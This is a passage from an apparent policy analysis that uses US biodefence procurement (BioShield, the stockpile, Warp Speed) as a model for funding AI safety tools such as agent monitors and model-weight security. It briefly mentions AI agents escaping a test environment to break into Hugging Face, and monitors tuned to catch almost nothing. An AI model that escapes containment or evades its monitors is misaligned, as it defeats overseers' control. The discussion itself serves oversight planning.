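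Companies do have one official guide to future demand, the multi-year budget that PHEMCE's members prepare. The latest edition, ASPR's *Public Health Emergency Medical Countermeasures Enterprise Multiyear Budget* (2026), came out in July. It lists $1.8 billion for BARDA in 2026, $13.7 billion in 2027, $8.5 billion in 2028 and $11 billion in 2029.

The 2026 figure is the President's proposal. It appears to combine development, BioShield and pandemic influenza, since those three accounts add up exactly to the figure given for 2025. Congress provided about $2.2 billion for the three accounts for 2026. The later figures are officials' professional judgement of what the work would cost, made without weighing it against other government spending, and nobody has asked Congress for $13.7 billion. The House bill would provide about $2.3 billion for the same three accounts, roughly a sixth of the estimated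 need, and the President's request is lower.

A company that built a factory because of the July plan would therefore be taking a large risk. ASPR acknowledges that appropriations have never been enough to meet all of PHEMCE's requirements. The law calls for a new plan by 15 March each year, but the previous one came out in March 2024. Prashant Yadav, a medical supply expert at the Council on Foreign Relations, told CIDRAP that the document does not set out a cohesive plan of action (*Federal health agencies say they need a big funding bump*).

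Companies can use the plan to see which products officials want most, but not whether officials will be able to pay for them. Pandemic influenza gets the largest share of the planned funding of any single threat, followed by broad-spectrum drugs against resistant infections.

### Contracts that end early

Money already appropriated does not protect a supplier if the department no longer wants the product. On 5 August 2025, HHS announced that BARDA would wind down its work on mRNA vaccines, which train the immune system by instructing the body to make a harmless piece of a virus. The decision affected 22 projects worth nearly $500 million.

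Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, said the data showed that these vaccines "fail to protect effectively against upper respiratory infections like COVID and flu". He promised to move the money to safer, broader types of vaccine that would keep working as viruses mutated.

The 22 projects included both existing contracts and proposals. HHS terminated contracts with Emory University and Tiba Biotech, removed the mRNA work from contracts with three other organisations, and rejected proposals from Pfizer, Sanofi Pasteur and others. It also restructured several projects run jointly with the Defense Department. Bloomberg Law's *HHS Cancels mRNA Vaccine Projects Worth About $500 Million* (2025) listed one of these, a bird flu vaccine project involving Moderna, as cancelled. HHS let some contracts in their final stages continue so that the taxpayer money already spent on them would not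 be wasted. It also told the manager of BARDA's venture fund to stop investing in mRNA companies.

The $500 million therefore overstates what companies lost under signed contracts, because it includes proposals that were rejected before any contract existed. In May 2025, HHS had also revoked a Moderna contract worth nearly $600 million for a bird flu vaccine, according to The Cancer Letter's *HHS halts nearly $500M in mRNA-related vaccine contracts*.

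Critics disputed both the science and the wisdom of the August decision. In AJMC's *RFK Jr Axes $500 Million in Funding for mRNA Vaccine Development* (2025), the vaccine specialist Paul Offit called it "just wrong". He considered the vaccines remarkably safe and effective, and feared the cuts would leave the country vulnerable in a future pandemic. Peter Hotez, another vaccine scientist, warned that the decision signaled the federal government might no longer be a reliable driver of biomedical innovation. The Washington Post's *RFK Jr. announces end to some mRNA contracts* (2025) reported that the announcement followed months of pressure from anti-vaccine activists.

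Hotez's objection matters most to anyone designing a purchase fund, and it would have some force even if Kennedy were right about the vaccines. BARDA's stage gates already let officials stop a project that produces poor results. In August HHS gave a single reason for ending work on a whole technology, and did not report that any of the 22 projects had missed a milestone. A supplier that does better work is less likely to miss a milestone, but it can do little about a new secretary who distrusts its technology.

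On the same day, BARDA ordered a partial termination of a large trial it was funding for Vaxart, a company that does not use mRNA. The trial was testing a COVID-19 vaccine pill that Vaxart is developing. According to Vaxart (2026), the order cut the number of participants by about half and reduced the available funding by about $116 million, to roughly $345 million.

A partial termination can weaken a trial's evidence as well as the company's finances. Halving the number of participants widens the margin of error by about 40%, which makes a real benefit harder to detect. Vaxart still enrolled more than 5,000 people in the main part of the trial, and in June 2026 BARDA released about $29 million to finish it and analyse the results. The company expects to report 12-month data from that group in the first half of 2027.

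These were all development projects, so they do not show that HHS would abandon a BioShield purchase as readily. However, if HHS did end a purchase contract for its own convenience, the company could generally recover the cost of its work but not the profit it expected from the sale.

### A law that needs renewing

The legislation behind the programme is also out of date, and on 24 November 2026 Representatives Lori Trahan and Neal Dunn introduced a bill to renew it. Trahan's *Trahan Dunn Introduce The Protecting Americans from All-Hazards Preparedness Act* (2026) says that core authorities expired in 2023, creating uncertainty for health agencies, private companies and suppliers.

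BARDA and BioShield are still operating. ASPR lists the authorizations for both as indefinite, and Congress has appropriated money for them every year since 2023. This is another reason to distinguish authorization from appropriation, since a programme can have money after parts of its governing law have expired, or have a generous authorization and little money.

The lapse still matters because Congress usually fixes the programme's rules when it renews the programme. Earlier renewals let BARDA sign purchase contracts further ahead and changed how it could use its money. The new bill was introduced less than six weeks before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and if it has not passed by then, it will have to be reintroduced.

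### The price of doubt

Suppliers will charge more if they are unsure the government will pay. The company in the earlier purchase example has an expected cost of $160 million and a 30% chance of delivering. If it is paid only on delivery and is sure the government will pay, it breaks even at a price of about $533 million.

Now suppose the company sees only an 80% chance that the government will pay for a product that works. Its overall chance of being paid falls from 30% to 0.3 × 0.8, or 24%, and the break-even price rises to $160 million ÷ 0.24, or about $667 million. If the government still offers $533 million, the company expects to receive $128 million for $160 million of work and has no reason to start.

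| Company's estimate of the chance of being paid on delivery | Break-even price | Average cost to taxpayers if the government in fact always pays |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $533 million | $160 million |
| 90% | $593 million | $178 million |
| 80% | $667 million | $200 million |

The last column shows how much a poor reputation costs a government that always pays. If companies are right to doubt the government, taxpayers spend $160 million on average whatever the price, because the government sometimes fails to pay. If the government always pays but companies believe it will do so only 80% of the time, taxpayers spend an extra $40 million on average for no added benefit.

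Early payments reduce the problem because the company has less money at risk when budgets change. In the earlier example, the first payment could be at most $160 million, out of a total price of about $427 million, without tempting the company to quit after stage one. If the company is sure of that payment but sees only an 80% chance of the second, the total has to rise by 16%, to about $493 million. It would have to rise by 25% if all the money depended on delivery.

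Investors who dislike risk would demand more, and some would refuse at any price.

### What would make an AI safety fund credible

An AI safety fund would start at a disadvantage because it would have no record of paying suppliers. They would look instead at how the government has treated other technologies and at reversals in its AI policy, such as the cancelled signing ceremony of May 2026.

The most useful protection is to set aside the full price when the government signs a contract. This is easier for AI tools than for drugs because the contracts should be shorter. For example, the repaired contract for protecting model weights would cost up to $370 million before any updates: up to $240 million for development, $90 million for the guaranteed three years of fees, and $40 million for installation in 20 data centres. If Congress provided $400 million in one year, available until spent,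 officials could sign the contract and cover every guaranteed payment without another vote or a ten-year advance appropriation.

An advance appropriation would be more useful for companies that do not have a contract yet. A start-up deciding in 2027 whether to build a software repair tool wants to know that there will be money to buy it in 2029. Three years of funding would probably be enough. Even if every purchase depended on yearly votes, a three-year promise would be safer than an eight-year one. If the risk of losing the funding were 3% each year, a three-year promise would have a 91% chance of being kept.

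Companies need a different protection against cancellations like those of August 2025, because Congress had not withdrawn the money. The contract could require a cancellation payment whenever the government stops for a reason other than the product's failure. If a company sees an 80% chance of full payment for a working product, a guarantee of half the price in the other 20% of cases lowers its break-even price from $667 million to $593 million. The fund would have to set aside money for the cancellation payment too, or the company could not count on receiving it.

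A cancellation payment would make cancelling expensive enough that officials would want good evidence first. It would not stop a determined secretary, and arguably it shouldn't, since voters are entitled to a government that can change course. The independent tester should decide whether the product has failed, because otherwise officials could avoid the payment by declaring a failure themselves.

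Direct contracts between the supplier and the five developers in the repaired contract would also help, because most of the annual fee would continue even if the government withdrew. The supplier would then depend on the developers' finances and goodwill, but it would be less likely to lose all six payers at once than to lose a sole payer.

### The case against locking the money in

The usual objection is that nobody knows which AI safety tools the country will need. If Congress had set aside $1 billion in 2024 to buy fixed tests of hacking ability, much of the money might have gone to tests that the best models would nearly master within two years, as happened with Cybench.

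BioShield's first decade offers some support for this view. If Congress had strictly limited the Special Reserve Fund to purchases, $1.8 billion of development work would have needed other funding while part of the fund went unused.

Refusing to lock money in mainly shifts the risk of obsolescence from the government to the company, and has less effect on the cost. Suppose a tool has a 20% chance of being out of date by the time it is ready. If the government may refuse an outdated tool, the company has an 80% chance of being paid and needs a price of $667 million. If the government must buy the tool anyway, the company needs only $533 million, but one purchase in five is useless, so the government spends $533 million ÷ 0.8, or $667 million, for each useful tool.

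Stopping early saves money if the parties can tell after stage one that the tool will be out of date, because they can avoid spending $160 million on stage two. Expected development costs fall from $160 million to $144 million, and the cost of each useful tool falls from $667 million to $600 million. The government has to pay for the work completed by then, or the company will have a strong incentive to insist that its tool is still needed.

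Unlike the risk of obsolescence, political risk is created by the government. A tool does not become less useful when a budget negotiation goes badly, so the extra money suppliers charge to cover that possibility is wasted. An AI safety fund should remove as much political risk as it can and manage obsolescence through stage gates and short terms.

Congress could protect money that officials have committed to a contract and leave the rest flexible. For example, it might provide three years of funding for tools against a particular threat, such as AI attacks on essential software, without naming the tools. Officials would review the list of tools every year, and changes would not affect signed contracts.

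Congress would also have to decide what happens to money still uncommitted after three years. If it goes back to the Treasury, officials will be tempted to sign weak contracts just before the deadline, and the VaxGen award showed how much damage a premature contract can do. It would be better to let them move the money into early development for the same threat, as Congress did with most of what it took from the Special Reserve Fund. The rule should be in the law from the start, so that companies know which money is reserved for purchases.

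## Stockpiles, upkeep and use

Even when Congress has set aside the full price of a product, someone also has to pay for its upkeep. Vaccines in the Strategic National Stockpile need storage space and staff, and they expire. According to *The Strategic National Stockpile* (Kuiken and Gottron, 2023), BioShield usually pays for a product and its replacements until the FDA approves it, and the stockpile's own yearly budget pays after that.

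A silver-coated bandage took seven years to move from BARDA funding to the stockpile's budget. BARDA hired the developer in 2013 to study whether the bandages could treat burns from radiation and chemical weapons, and bought some for the stockpile in 2015. The FDA approved the bandages for sulphur mustard burns in 2019, and the stockpile's budget began paying for their upkeep in 2020, according to GAO's *HHS Should Address Strategic National Stockpile Requirements and Inventory Risks* (2022).

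The government bought the bandages in 2015 and has to replace them when they expire. To get them to patients, it also needs transport and hospitals that know how to request them. Any of these tasks can fail even if the others succeed.

### The bill after approval

Each product that BARDA brings to approval adds to the costs of the office that runs the stockpile, but no rule requires that office to keep buying it. GAO reported that BioShield spent $257 million between 2015 and 2022 on eight BARDA-supported products because the stockpile's budget could not cover them. Officials estimated that the stockpile needed $1.8 billion in fiscal year 2022 to take over the products coming from BARDA and maintain what it already had, but Congress provided $845 million.

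ASPR (2026) expects to transfer as many as thirteen more products to the stockpile by fiscal year 2029, but acknowledges that the stockpile's budget still has not kept pace with the cost. Its planners estimate that the stockpile needs $2.1 billion for 2027, according to CIDRAP, while the President has requested $938 million.

The stockpile has therefore held a wide range of products in small quantities. GAO found that the July 2021 inventory included most of the types of product experts had recommended, but too few doses of most of them. Running costs also take a large share of the money. Between 2015 and 2021, excluding COVID-19 relief, HHS spent $4.8 billion on products and another $1.6 billion on storage, transport, staff and other costs.

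Since 1986 the FDA and the Defense Department have run a programme that tests stored drugs and extends their expiry dates if they are still good. But vaccines and antitoxins, which are among the most expensive items stored, do not qualify, according to the Congressional Research Service.

The other way is to pay the manufacturer to hold the stock, sell it to ordinary customers before it expires, and replace it with fresh supplies. BioShield has contracts like this for two radiation treatments that hospitals also use. The method fails if the stockpile is larger than the market can absorb, as Kuiken and Gottron note of some antibiotics, and it cannot work for an anthrax vaccine with few other buyers.

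### The smallpox vaccine that expired

The Danish company Bavarian Nordic makes a smallpox vaccine, now called Jynneos, that is suitable for people who can't take the older vaccine because of medical conditions. According to the Congressional Research Service, BioShield committed $652 million between 2007 and 2013 to buy 24 million doses, enough to protect 12 million people at two doses each.

The doses lasted only three years. About 28 million had expired by 2017, and officials chose not to replace them, according to *US let 28M monkeypox vaccine doses expire* (Becker's Hospital Review), which cites the New York Times. *US considers use of expired monkeypox vaccines amid rising demand for doses* (Endpoints News) cites the same newspaper but gives about 20 million. The higher figure exceeds BioShield's 24 million doses, so it may include other purchases. At BioShield's average price of about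 $27 a dose, even 20 million doses would have cost more than $540 million.

Officials let the doses expire because they wanted to spend the money on a freeze-dried version with a longer shelf life. This was a reasonable aim, since keeping 24 million doses fresh would have meant replacing a third of them every year. That would have cost about $217 million, or 40% of the stockpile's regular budget for 2014. But the freeze-dried version took years to reach approval, and the old doses expired in the meantime.

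The first American case of the 2022 mpox outbreak appeared on 18 May. Jynneos also protects against mpox, but the stockpile had only 2,400 doses, which officials kept for laboratory workers and government health staff, according to GAO's *Mpox Response Highlights Need for HHS to Address Recurring Challenges* (2024).

| Stage | Amount |
|---|---|
| Doses bought through BioShield, 2007 to 2013 | 24 million |
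| Doses that later expired | About 20 million to 28 million |
| Doses in the stockpile at the first American case | 2,400 |
| Vials the government owned in Denmark | More than 1 million |
| Vials sent to states and cities by August 2023 | 951,788 |
| Doses given to people by August 2023 | 1,257,943 |

The fourth row shows that expiry was only part of the problem. Reason's *The Feds Monkey Around With Monkeypox* reported that the government had bought 1.4 million new vials in 2020 but could not quickly bring over the more than one million doses that were in Denmark. Regulators first had to clear the manufacturer's facility. *The U.S. has tens of thousands of monkeypox vaccines at the ready* (Prater, 2022) reported that the stockpile held 36,000 doses by early June, with another 36,000 on the way.

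ASPR has defended its response. It ordered 372,000 vials from its reserves when the country had 35 known cases. The plan at the time was to vaccinate people around each case, and the order was more than that required. But the outbreak grew far beyond that plan, and infections peaked in early August.

The government also owned more than 100 million doses of the older smallpox vaccine, ACAM2000. It can cause heart inflammation in roughly 6 of every 1,000 people who receive it, according to AzPHA's *Why is the monkeypox vaccine in short supply* (2022). Officials might accept that risk in a smallpox attack, but it is much harder to justify for mpox, which killed 55 of about 31,000 known American patients.

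Local health departments had trouble even after supplies improved. Jynneos needs cold storage, and the states and cities that receive stockpile products must store and distribute them at their own expense. GAO found that some states and cities did not know how to request supplies or whom to ask during the COVID-19 and mpox emergencies. Local officials also complained that ASPR and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) each kept referring them to the other agency.

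In August the FDA allowed a smaller dose injected into the skin, so one vial could provide up to five doses. A year later, ASPR's *U.S. MPV Vaccine Supply Strategy* (2023) recorded only about 1.3 doses given per vial sent out. The number of vials sent out is therefore a poor guide to how many people the vaccine protected. The ratio does not measure waste, because some vials went out before the change and others may have stayed in refrigerators.

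### One buyer and one seller

The government depends on a single company for its anthrax vaccine, which expires after four years, so it has to keep ordering more. In 2016, stockpile planners named five products that the government should buy partly to keep their factories running. Four were for anthrax and smallpox and came from one manufacturer. GAO found that HHS spent $1.7 billion on those four between 2015 and 2021, more than a third of its spending on stockpile products outside COVID-19 relief.

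GAO did not name the manufacturer, but its description fits Emergent BioSolutions, which makes the country's licensed anthrax vaccines. The government is the main customer for all four products.

Orders continued in 2026. In May, Emergent BioSolutions (2026) announced one worth about $64.5 million for its botulism antitoxin, under a ten-year contract with ASPR. In September, it announced that BARDA had ordered about $24 million worth of Cyfendus, its newer anthrax vaccine. The stockpile's budget normally takes over once the FDA approves a product, but BARDA was still paying for Cyfendus three years after its approval in July 2023. Emergent also won an order of up to $21.5 million from the Department of War for its older anthrax vaccine.

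The vaccine has no market price because it has only one buyer and one seller. Suppose Emergent needs $40 million a year to keep a factory open, and the government would have to spend $100 million a year to get the same vaccine elsewhere. Any price between those figures leaves both sides better off than no deal, so the price depends on who bargains better. Emergent can warn that the factory will close, while the government can delay its orders, but only until its stock starts to expire.

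A second supplier would strengthen the government's position, but few companies would build a factory to share a market this small. GAO suggests that the lack of competition may raise the price HHS pays. HHS is also less free to cut orders, because doing so could close the only factory. Some of the money it spends on vaccine therefore pays to maintain the capacity to make more.

A government that relied on one supplier to protect model weights would have less time to find another, because a security system can become vulnerable as soon as someone finds a new way to break in.

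### What a stockpile of software would be

A government could store an AI safety tool for almost nothing. A monitor saved on a disk will not change in ten years, but by then developers will have replaced the models it was written to watch. They may also have changed how agents use tools, or the internal activity that the monitor reads. Upkeep therefore means revising and retesting the tool, whereas a new batch of vaccine is meant to be identical to the old one.

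The cost of maintaining a vaccine depends mostly on the number of doses, while a tool's upkeep depends on how many different systems it has to fit and how often they change. Suppose a monitor costs $20 million to build and $1 million to adapt to each new model. If five developers each release two major models a year, upkeep costs $10 million a year and equals the cost of building the monitor after two years. Adding a hundred customers who use the same models would cost little more.

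These costs would limit how many tools a government could keep. A fund with $100 million a year could maintain ten tools like this one but would have nothing left to buy another. BioShield's experience suggests putting purchases and upkeep in the same budget, so that officials who want a new tool have to count its later costs. They would also need to retire tools that are no longer worth maintaining.

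If a tool has ordinary customers, the government could copy the arrangement in which manufacturers rotate their own stock. Agent monitors would suit this best, because the supplier would update them for paying customers anyway, and the government would pay for the right to use the latest version. Protection against the most capable thieves has a smaller private market, so the government might have to pay for most of its upkeep, as it does with the anthrax vaccine.

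Officials would also need to plan faster for AI safety tools than they do for the medical stockpile. HHS reviews that stockpile to guide purchases about three years ahead, but it completed no reviews for 2017, 2018 or 2019, so it based later purchases on old reviews and its own discretion. A list of AI monitors that officials had not reviewed for three years would probably be useless.

The closest medical model for a monitor for AI agents may be the part of the stockpile that the government keeps close to where it will be needed, the nerve agent antidotes at more than 1,340 sites around the country. Kuiken and Gottron describe ready-made packages of general supplies that can reach any part of the country within 12 hours, but people exposed to some nerve agents need treatment within minutes. An AI monitor also has to be in place before the emergency. A copy in a government archive could not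 have stopped the break-in at Hugging Face, because the monitor needed to be running inside OpenAI's test environment when the agents got out.

A stockpile of AI safety tools would therefore consist of working installations, with engineers under contract to keep them current. Officials should measure it by how many of the intended systems run a version that passed its latest test. Counting licences would mislead them, much as counting vials would have in 2022.

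### Getting developers to use a tool

Agent monitors, like security systems for model weights, often have to run inside a frontier developer's own systems. A government that owns a good monitor could give it away, require its use in government contracts, or require it by law.

| Approach | Which developers it reaches | Why they would comply | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free licence | Any that want the tool | It helps their own business | The licence fee may be a small part of the cost |
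| Condition of government contracts | Those that sell to the government | They want to keep the sales | They can give up the sales, and agencies can waive the condition |
| Legal duty | All those under the country's laws | They face penalties | It takes time to pass, and a bad rule can impose a bad tool |

#### Free licensing

A free licence works best when the licence fee is the main obstacle, as it may be for a small company that deploys agents. For a frontier developer, the fee may hardly matter. Suppose a monitor costs $2 million a year to license and increases the computing power needed to run the developer's models by 2%. If the developer spends $5 billion a year on that computing power, the monitor costs it $102 million a year. Waiving the fee would remove less than 2% of that cost.

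The developer also has to let outside software into its most sensitive systems, and its engineers have to integrate it. A government could pay for some of that engineering, but would find it hard to compensate a developer for a slower product.

The government could license monitors and test suites free of charge to approved users only, instead of publishing them. Attackers can practise against a monitor that anyone can download, and developers may accidentally train their models on a published test suite.

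#### Conditions in government contracts

A contract condition gives the government as much leverage as its business is worth to the developer. The developer in the example would install the $102 million monitor to keep federal business that earns it $150 million a year in profit, but would give up business that earns it $50 million a year.

An agency might require strong protection for the data centre that serves it, while the developer keeps the same weights in less secure buildings elsewhere. To prevent theft, the requirement would have to cover every copy of the model, including copies the agency never uses, which is a lot to ask of a supplier in return for one contract.

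Agencies can usually write a contract condition sooner than Congress can pass a law, and they can correct it when the contract comes up for renewal. But the agencies that most need a model may be the first to ask for an exception, and a new administration can drop the condition.

#### A legal duty

A law could cover developers that don't sell to the government and models that developers use only internally. It would also keep a developer that installs a costly monitor from losing ground to domestic competitors. The law would not cover foreign developers beyond its jurisdiction, and it would be hard to enforce against people who run open models on their own computers.

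Lawmakers should require a result and leave the choice of product open. For example, the law could require protection that the independent tester finds can withstand a specified attacker. If the law instead named Company A's system, customers would be legally forced to buy from Company A. That would put the company in an even stronger position than Emergent, whose main customer can refuse to order.

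Even a well-written duty to use a safety tool does not guarantee that developers will use it properly. A developer could install a monitor but set it to raise so few alarms that it catches almost nothing. To guard against this, inspectors would have to test the tool where it runs, and developers would have to report what it missed.

The best choice depends on the tool. Free licensing may be enough for monitors that customers already want. Contract conditions are a good way to get the first few installations of a new security system, which would show whether it works in a real data centre and what it costs to run. Once it works, a legal duty is the only one of the three that would bind a developer that still refuses to install it. A legal duty is probably necessary from the start for monitoring the agents that developers use internally.

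### Tools that need no developer's consent

Software repair largely avoids the problem. A government can run a repair tool on any program whose code is public, without help from the company whose AI might attack it. But the program's maintainers still have to accept each repair, and its users have to install the update. Suppose the tool writes 1,000 good repairs. If maintainers accept 70% of them, and hospitals and power companies install 60% of those within a month, each organisation is on average still exposed to 580 of the 1,000 flaws at the end of that month.

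Publishing a repair can temporarily increase the risk, because attackers can study it to find the flaw and then look for organisations that have not updated. Funding for repairs should therefore also cover checking and installing them, just as local health departments needed more than a supply of vaccine. Hospitals with small technical staffs would need the most help.

Screening tools for DNA orders can also be used without an AI developer's permission. The government would instead have to persuade or require the companies that make DNA to run them. This may be easier, because a screening tool doesn't have to be built into a frontier model. Its supplier would still have to keep updating it as AI made dangerous sequences easier to disguise.

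The government can also monitor its own AI agents. An agency that uses agents to handle benefit claims, for example, could use a monitor to block them from deleting records or sending files outside the agency. Because the agency would choose the monitor and see when it failed, it could be the suppliers' first real customer. The monitor could watch the agents' actions without access to the model's internal workings.

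The government can run its own tests on any model it can buy or download. If a model is open, testers can examine its weights and remove its safeguards to see what a criminal could do with it. With other models, they can test only what the developer offers to customers, and the developer might refuse to sell to them. They would need the developer's cooperation, or a law, to test a model before release or without its safeguards. A government test team is still worth maintaining because it can start work the day a model comes out and does not have to rely only on the developer's account of what the model can do.

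## What the programme has delivered

In its first decade, Project BioShield committed about $3.3 billion to 12 countermeasures, which covered five of the 14 agents or groups of agents then on the list of material threats. The Congressional Research Service calculated that about 90% of the money went to anthrax, smallpox and botulinum toxin.

| Threat | Products under contract | Committed | Share |
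|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax | Two vaccines (one never delivered) and two treatments | $1,456 million | 44% |
| Smallpox | One vaccine and one antiviral | $1,085 million | 33% |
| Botulinum toxin | One antitoxin | $476 million | 14% |
| Radiation | Four treatments | $234 million | 7% |
| Nerve agents | One anti-seizure drug | $58 million | 2% |

Five of these products had no FDA approval of any kind when the government bought them: the two anthrax treatments, the botulism antitoxin, the newer smallpox vaccine and the smallpox drug tecovirimat. HHS spent $2.3 billion on them, 70% of the total, and the FDA later approved all five. These approvals are the best evidence that BioShield can bring unfinished medicines to approval. The one outright failure was VaxGen's vaccine.

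Another $950 million or so went to four products that the FDA had already approved for some use, including $700 million for the older anthrax vaccine. About $52 million of this paid for late-stage development of two of the drugs. The Congressional Research Service pointed out that HHS could have bought some BioShield products with other money, such as the stockpile's ordinary budget.

### What the latest totals count

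Officials and supporters usually measure BARDA's success by the number of FDA approvals it has supported. The total was 42 in 2018, according to ASPR, and 56 at the end of 2020, according to BARDA. ASPR put it at 110 in March 2026, up from 86 in January 2024.

The total combines approvals of drugs, licences for vaccines and clearances for medical devices and tests. To get a device cleared, a company usually has to show only that the device is about as safe and effective as one already on sale. A smallpox drug that took a decade to develop and a new version of a flu test each add one to the total. A second approved use for the same product can also add one, so there are fewer products than approvals. The FDA lists drugs and biological products separately from devices in its annual report on countermeasures.

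Influenza products accounted for 19 of the first 51 approvals, according to ASPR. The total then grew faster as emergency money arrived for Covid-19. BARDA announced its 85th approval or clearance, for a blood-test device, in December 2023, after more than 20 in a single year. ASPR acknowledges in its 2026 budget document that annual influenza money supported several of the approvals and supplemental money for emerging diseases supported others. Since 2024, the influenza programme has helped six tests for respiratory infections get clearance.

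These products are useful, but hospitals buy respiratory tests every winter, so a new test is weak evidence about whether a government can create a market for a drug that has no other buyers.

BioShield's own figures are a better guide to progress against the rare threats. ASPR reports that the programme has supported 39 products, 27 of which have reached the stockpile or a reserve held by the manufacturer. A table in the same document puts the second number at 34. The figure of 27 also appears in a summary from July 2024, so it may be out of date.

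In fiscal year 2025, ASPR reported ten newly licensed countermeasures against a target of four, but it missed two other goals. The number of products supported by BioShield stayed at 39 instead of rising to 43, and no new product became eligible for emergency authorisation, against a goal of one.

### Which threats still have nothing

Homeland Security now lists 17 material threats. ASPR's July 2024 summary names 26 products that BioShield had bought. Sorted by threat, they show how far the programme has spread since its first decade.

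| Material threat | Products bought through BioShield by July 2024 |
|---|---|
| Anthrax | Two vaccines, three antibody treatments and an antibiotic |
| Smallpox | One vaccine and two antivirals |
| Botulinum toxin | One antitoxin |
| Ebola | One vaccine and one antibody treatment |
| Radiological and nuclear agents | Seven radiation treatments and four products for burns |
| Blister agents | A wound dressing, also used for other burns |
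| Nerve agents | One anti-seizure drug |
| Pharmaceutical-based agents | A nasal spray for opioid overdose |
| Plague, tularaemia, glanders, melioidosis, typhus, Marburg, SARS-related coronaviruses, hydrogen cyanide, cyanide salts | None |

The last row contains nine of the 17 threats. Nine threats also lacked a BioShield product in 2014, although the Congressional Research Service gave the number as eight in its text. The two lists differ slightly because the older one has a single entry for the cyanides and includes Junin virus.

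BioShield covered five threats in its first decade. It has since added three more and expanded the supply of products for the original five. It has bought six products for anthrax and none for Marburg.

A threat in the last row may still have a treatment or vaccine. Doctors can treat plague with ordinary antibiotics, and Covid-19 vaccines came from other programmes. For such threats, officials may reasonably decide that another purchase would add little. Marburg is a gap, however, because the FDA has not approved any vaccine or treatment for it.

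Some products also cover only part of a threat. The approved Ebola products work against only the Zaire species of the virus. In July 2026, during an outbreak of the Bundibugyo species, ASPR's plan was for BARDA to start developing products against it as needed. According to the same plan, BARDA cannot currently pay for purchases or late-stage work aimed specifically at emerging diseases outside the material threats and pandemic influenza.

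### Operation Warp Speed

The most famous success with BARDA's methods was Operation Warp Speed, which was not part of BioShield. It was a partnership between the health and defence departments to speed up the development, manufacture and distribution of Covid-19 vaccines. The government announced it on 15 May 2020 and dropped the name in January 2021, but the partnership continued.

Warp Speed combined development funding and early purchases with manufacturing at risk, which means making a product in bulk before knowing whether it works. Companies normally wait for trial results first, but under Warp Speed they made doses while the trials were still running, and the government accepted that it might have to throw some away.

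BARDA funded early development, including a Moderna contract worth up to about $483 million. The Defense Department, acting for HHS, signed contracts and more flexible agreements with six vaccine companies or partnerships: AstraZeneca, Janssen, Moderna, Novavax, Pfizer with BioNTech, and Sanofi with GSK. GAO's *COVID-19* (2021) gives the sums and the timetable.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
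| March to June 2020 | Awards mainly paid for development, including clinical trials |
| July to December 2020 | Awards mainly paid for manufacturing or finished doses |
| December 2020 | The FDA authorised the first two vaccines for emergency use |
| By 14 March 2021 | The government had committed at least $20 billion |
| By 27 March 2021 | Three vaccines had authorisation, and Americans had received 147.8 million doses |
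| By 1 April 2021 | The government had bought 1.2 billion doses |

Three of the six COVID-19 vaccine candidates were in use within a year of the first awards. No earlier vaccine had been developed so quickly. The FDA did not authorise Novavax's vaccine until July 2022, and it never authorised AstraZeneca's or the one from Sanofi and GSK.

Warp Speed's managers had planned for some failures. According to GAO's *Operation Warp Speed* (2021), they chose vaccines that used different technologies to provoke an immune response. Suppose, for example, that each technology has a 70% chance of working against the virus, and each company has a 70% chance of making a good vaccine if its technology works. Six companies using the same technology have only a 70% chance of producing at least one good vaccine, because they all fail if the technology does. If the six companies are split evenly among three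 technologies, the chance rises to about 95%.

The American government gave Moderna development money and ordered doses from it, but only ordered doses from Pfizer. Both companies' vaccines were authorised in December 2020. This fits the small biodefence firms' complaint that they needed money during development. The comparison is rough, though, because it covers only two companies, and Pfizer's partner BioNTech had received German public money.

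Getting the vaccines to people went less well. In September 2020, GAO recommended that HHS and the Defense Department set a date for sharing a national plan for distributing and administering the vaccines. By January 2021, the rollout was falling short of expectations. State officials often didn't know how many doses they would receive or when, so local clinics could not plan appointments.

### Why Warp Speed is weak evidence for ordinary years

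Warp Speed shows that governments can combine these methods successfully in an emergency, but it provides much less evidence about whether they would work for a threat that may never arrive.

The need for a Covid-19 vaccine was obvious. By late March 2021, the disease had killed more than 545,000 Americans. Companies could count on their vaccines being used, and other governments were also waiting to buy them. A company making an anthrax vaccine cannot count on its product being used or on other governments buying it.

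Warp Speed also committed about six times as much money in roughly a year as BioShield did in its first ten years. This let officials back six vaccine candidates and order more than three doses for every person in the country. A programme with $850 million a year for 17 threats can rarely pay for a second attempt at the same product.

The science was unusually favourable too. Earlier research on related coronaviruses had shown which part of the virus a vaccine should target. The virus was also spreading so widely that trials could compare infections among vaccinated and unvaccinated volunteers within months. Researchers can't run such trials for smallpox because it no longer circulates.

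Manufacturing at risk, before trial results arrive, is particularly hard to justify in ordinary years. Suppose a vaccine costs $500 million to make in bulk and has a 50% chance of working. Starting early wastes $250 million on average but makes the vaccine available four months sooner, which can be worth far more than that in a pandemic. Now suppose the vaccine is for an attack with a 1% chance of happening each year, and having it in time would prevent $50 billion in harm if it works. The chance of an attack in those four months is about 0.33%, and the vaccine would work in only half of those cases, so starting early is worth about $83 million on average. That is less than the $250 million wasted, so it would be better to wait for the results.

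### What outside reviewers examined

Government auditors and advisers have reviewed the system several times, mostly looking at how officials plan, buy and distribute products.

For its April 2021 report on Covid-19 vaccines, GAO read the award documents for all six candidates and heard from the six companies, as well as from organisations representing state health officials and hospitals. It judged that federal coordination and communication would be essential as more people became eligible for vaccination. GAO's earlier and later investigations also found problems beyond funding: a premature contract with VaxGen, a stockpile with too few doses of most products, and local officials who did not know how to request supplies during the mpox outbreak.

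In BioShield's first decade, an internal HHS review in 2010 and a review by the National Biodefense Science Board, a group of outside advisers, both found that planners had given too little attention to the cost of storing and replacing what they bought. HHS then began preparing five-year budgets that included these costs, and Congress made such budgets a legal requirement in 2013. The expired smallpox vaccine and the stockpile's present shortfall suggest that officials now anticipate these costs but still don't have the money to cover them.

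The National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine reviewed PHEMCE at ASPR's request in *Ensuring an Effective Public Health Emergency Medical Countermeasures Enterprise* (2021). The review recommended that PHEMCE state its mission and principles more clearly, change how it operates, work more closely with companies and other outside partners, and attend to legal and policy obstacles. These are sensible changes for a coordinating body, but Congress cannot use them to judge whether the medicines were worth their price.

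In 2014, the Congressional Research Service identified the concentration of BioShield money on three threats as a matter for congressional oversight, but noted several possible good reasons for it. For example, a commercial drug might already deal with one of the other threats, or a countermeasure might be too slow to distribute in an attack. The service also warned that it is difficult to tell how much safer BioShield has made the country.

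### Paying for an attack that has not happened

What BioShield has achieved is hard to measure because most of its products have never been used in the kind of attack they were made for. There is therefore little basis for comparing how the United States has fared with how it would have fared without the programme.

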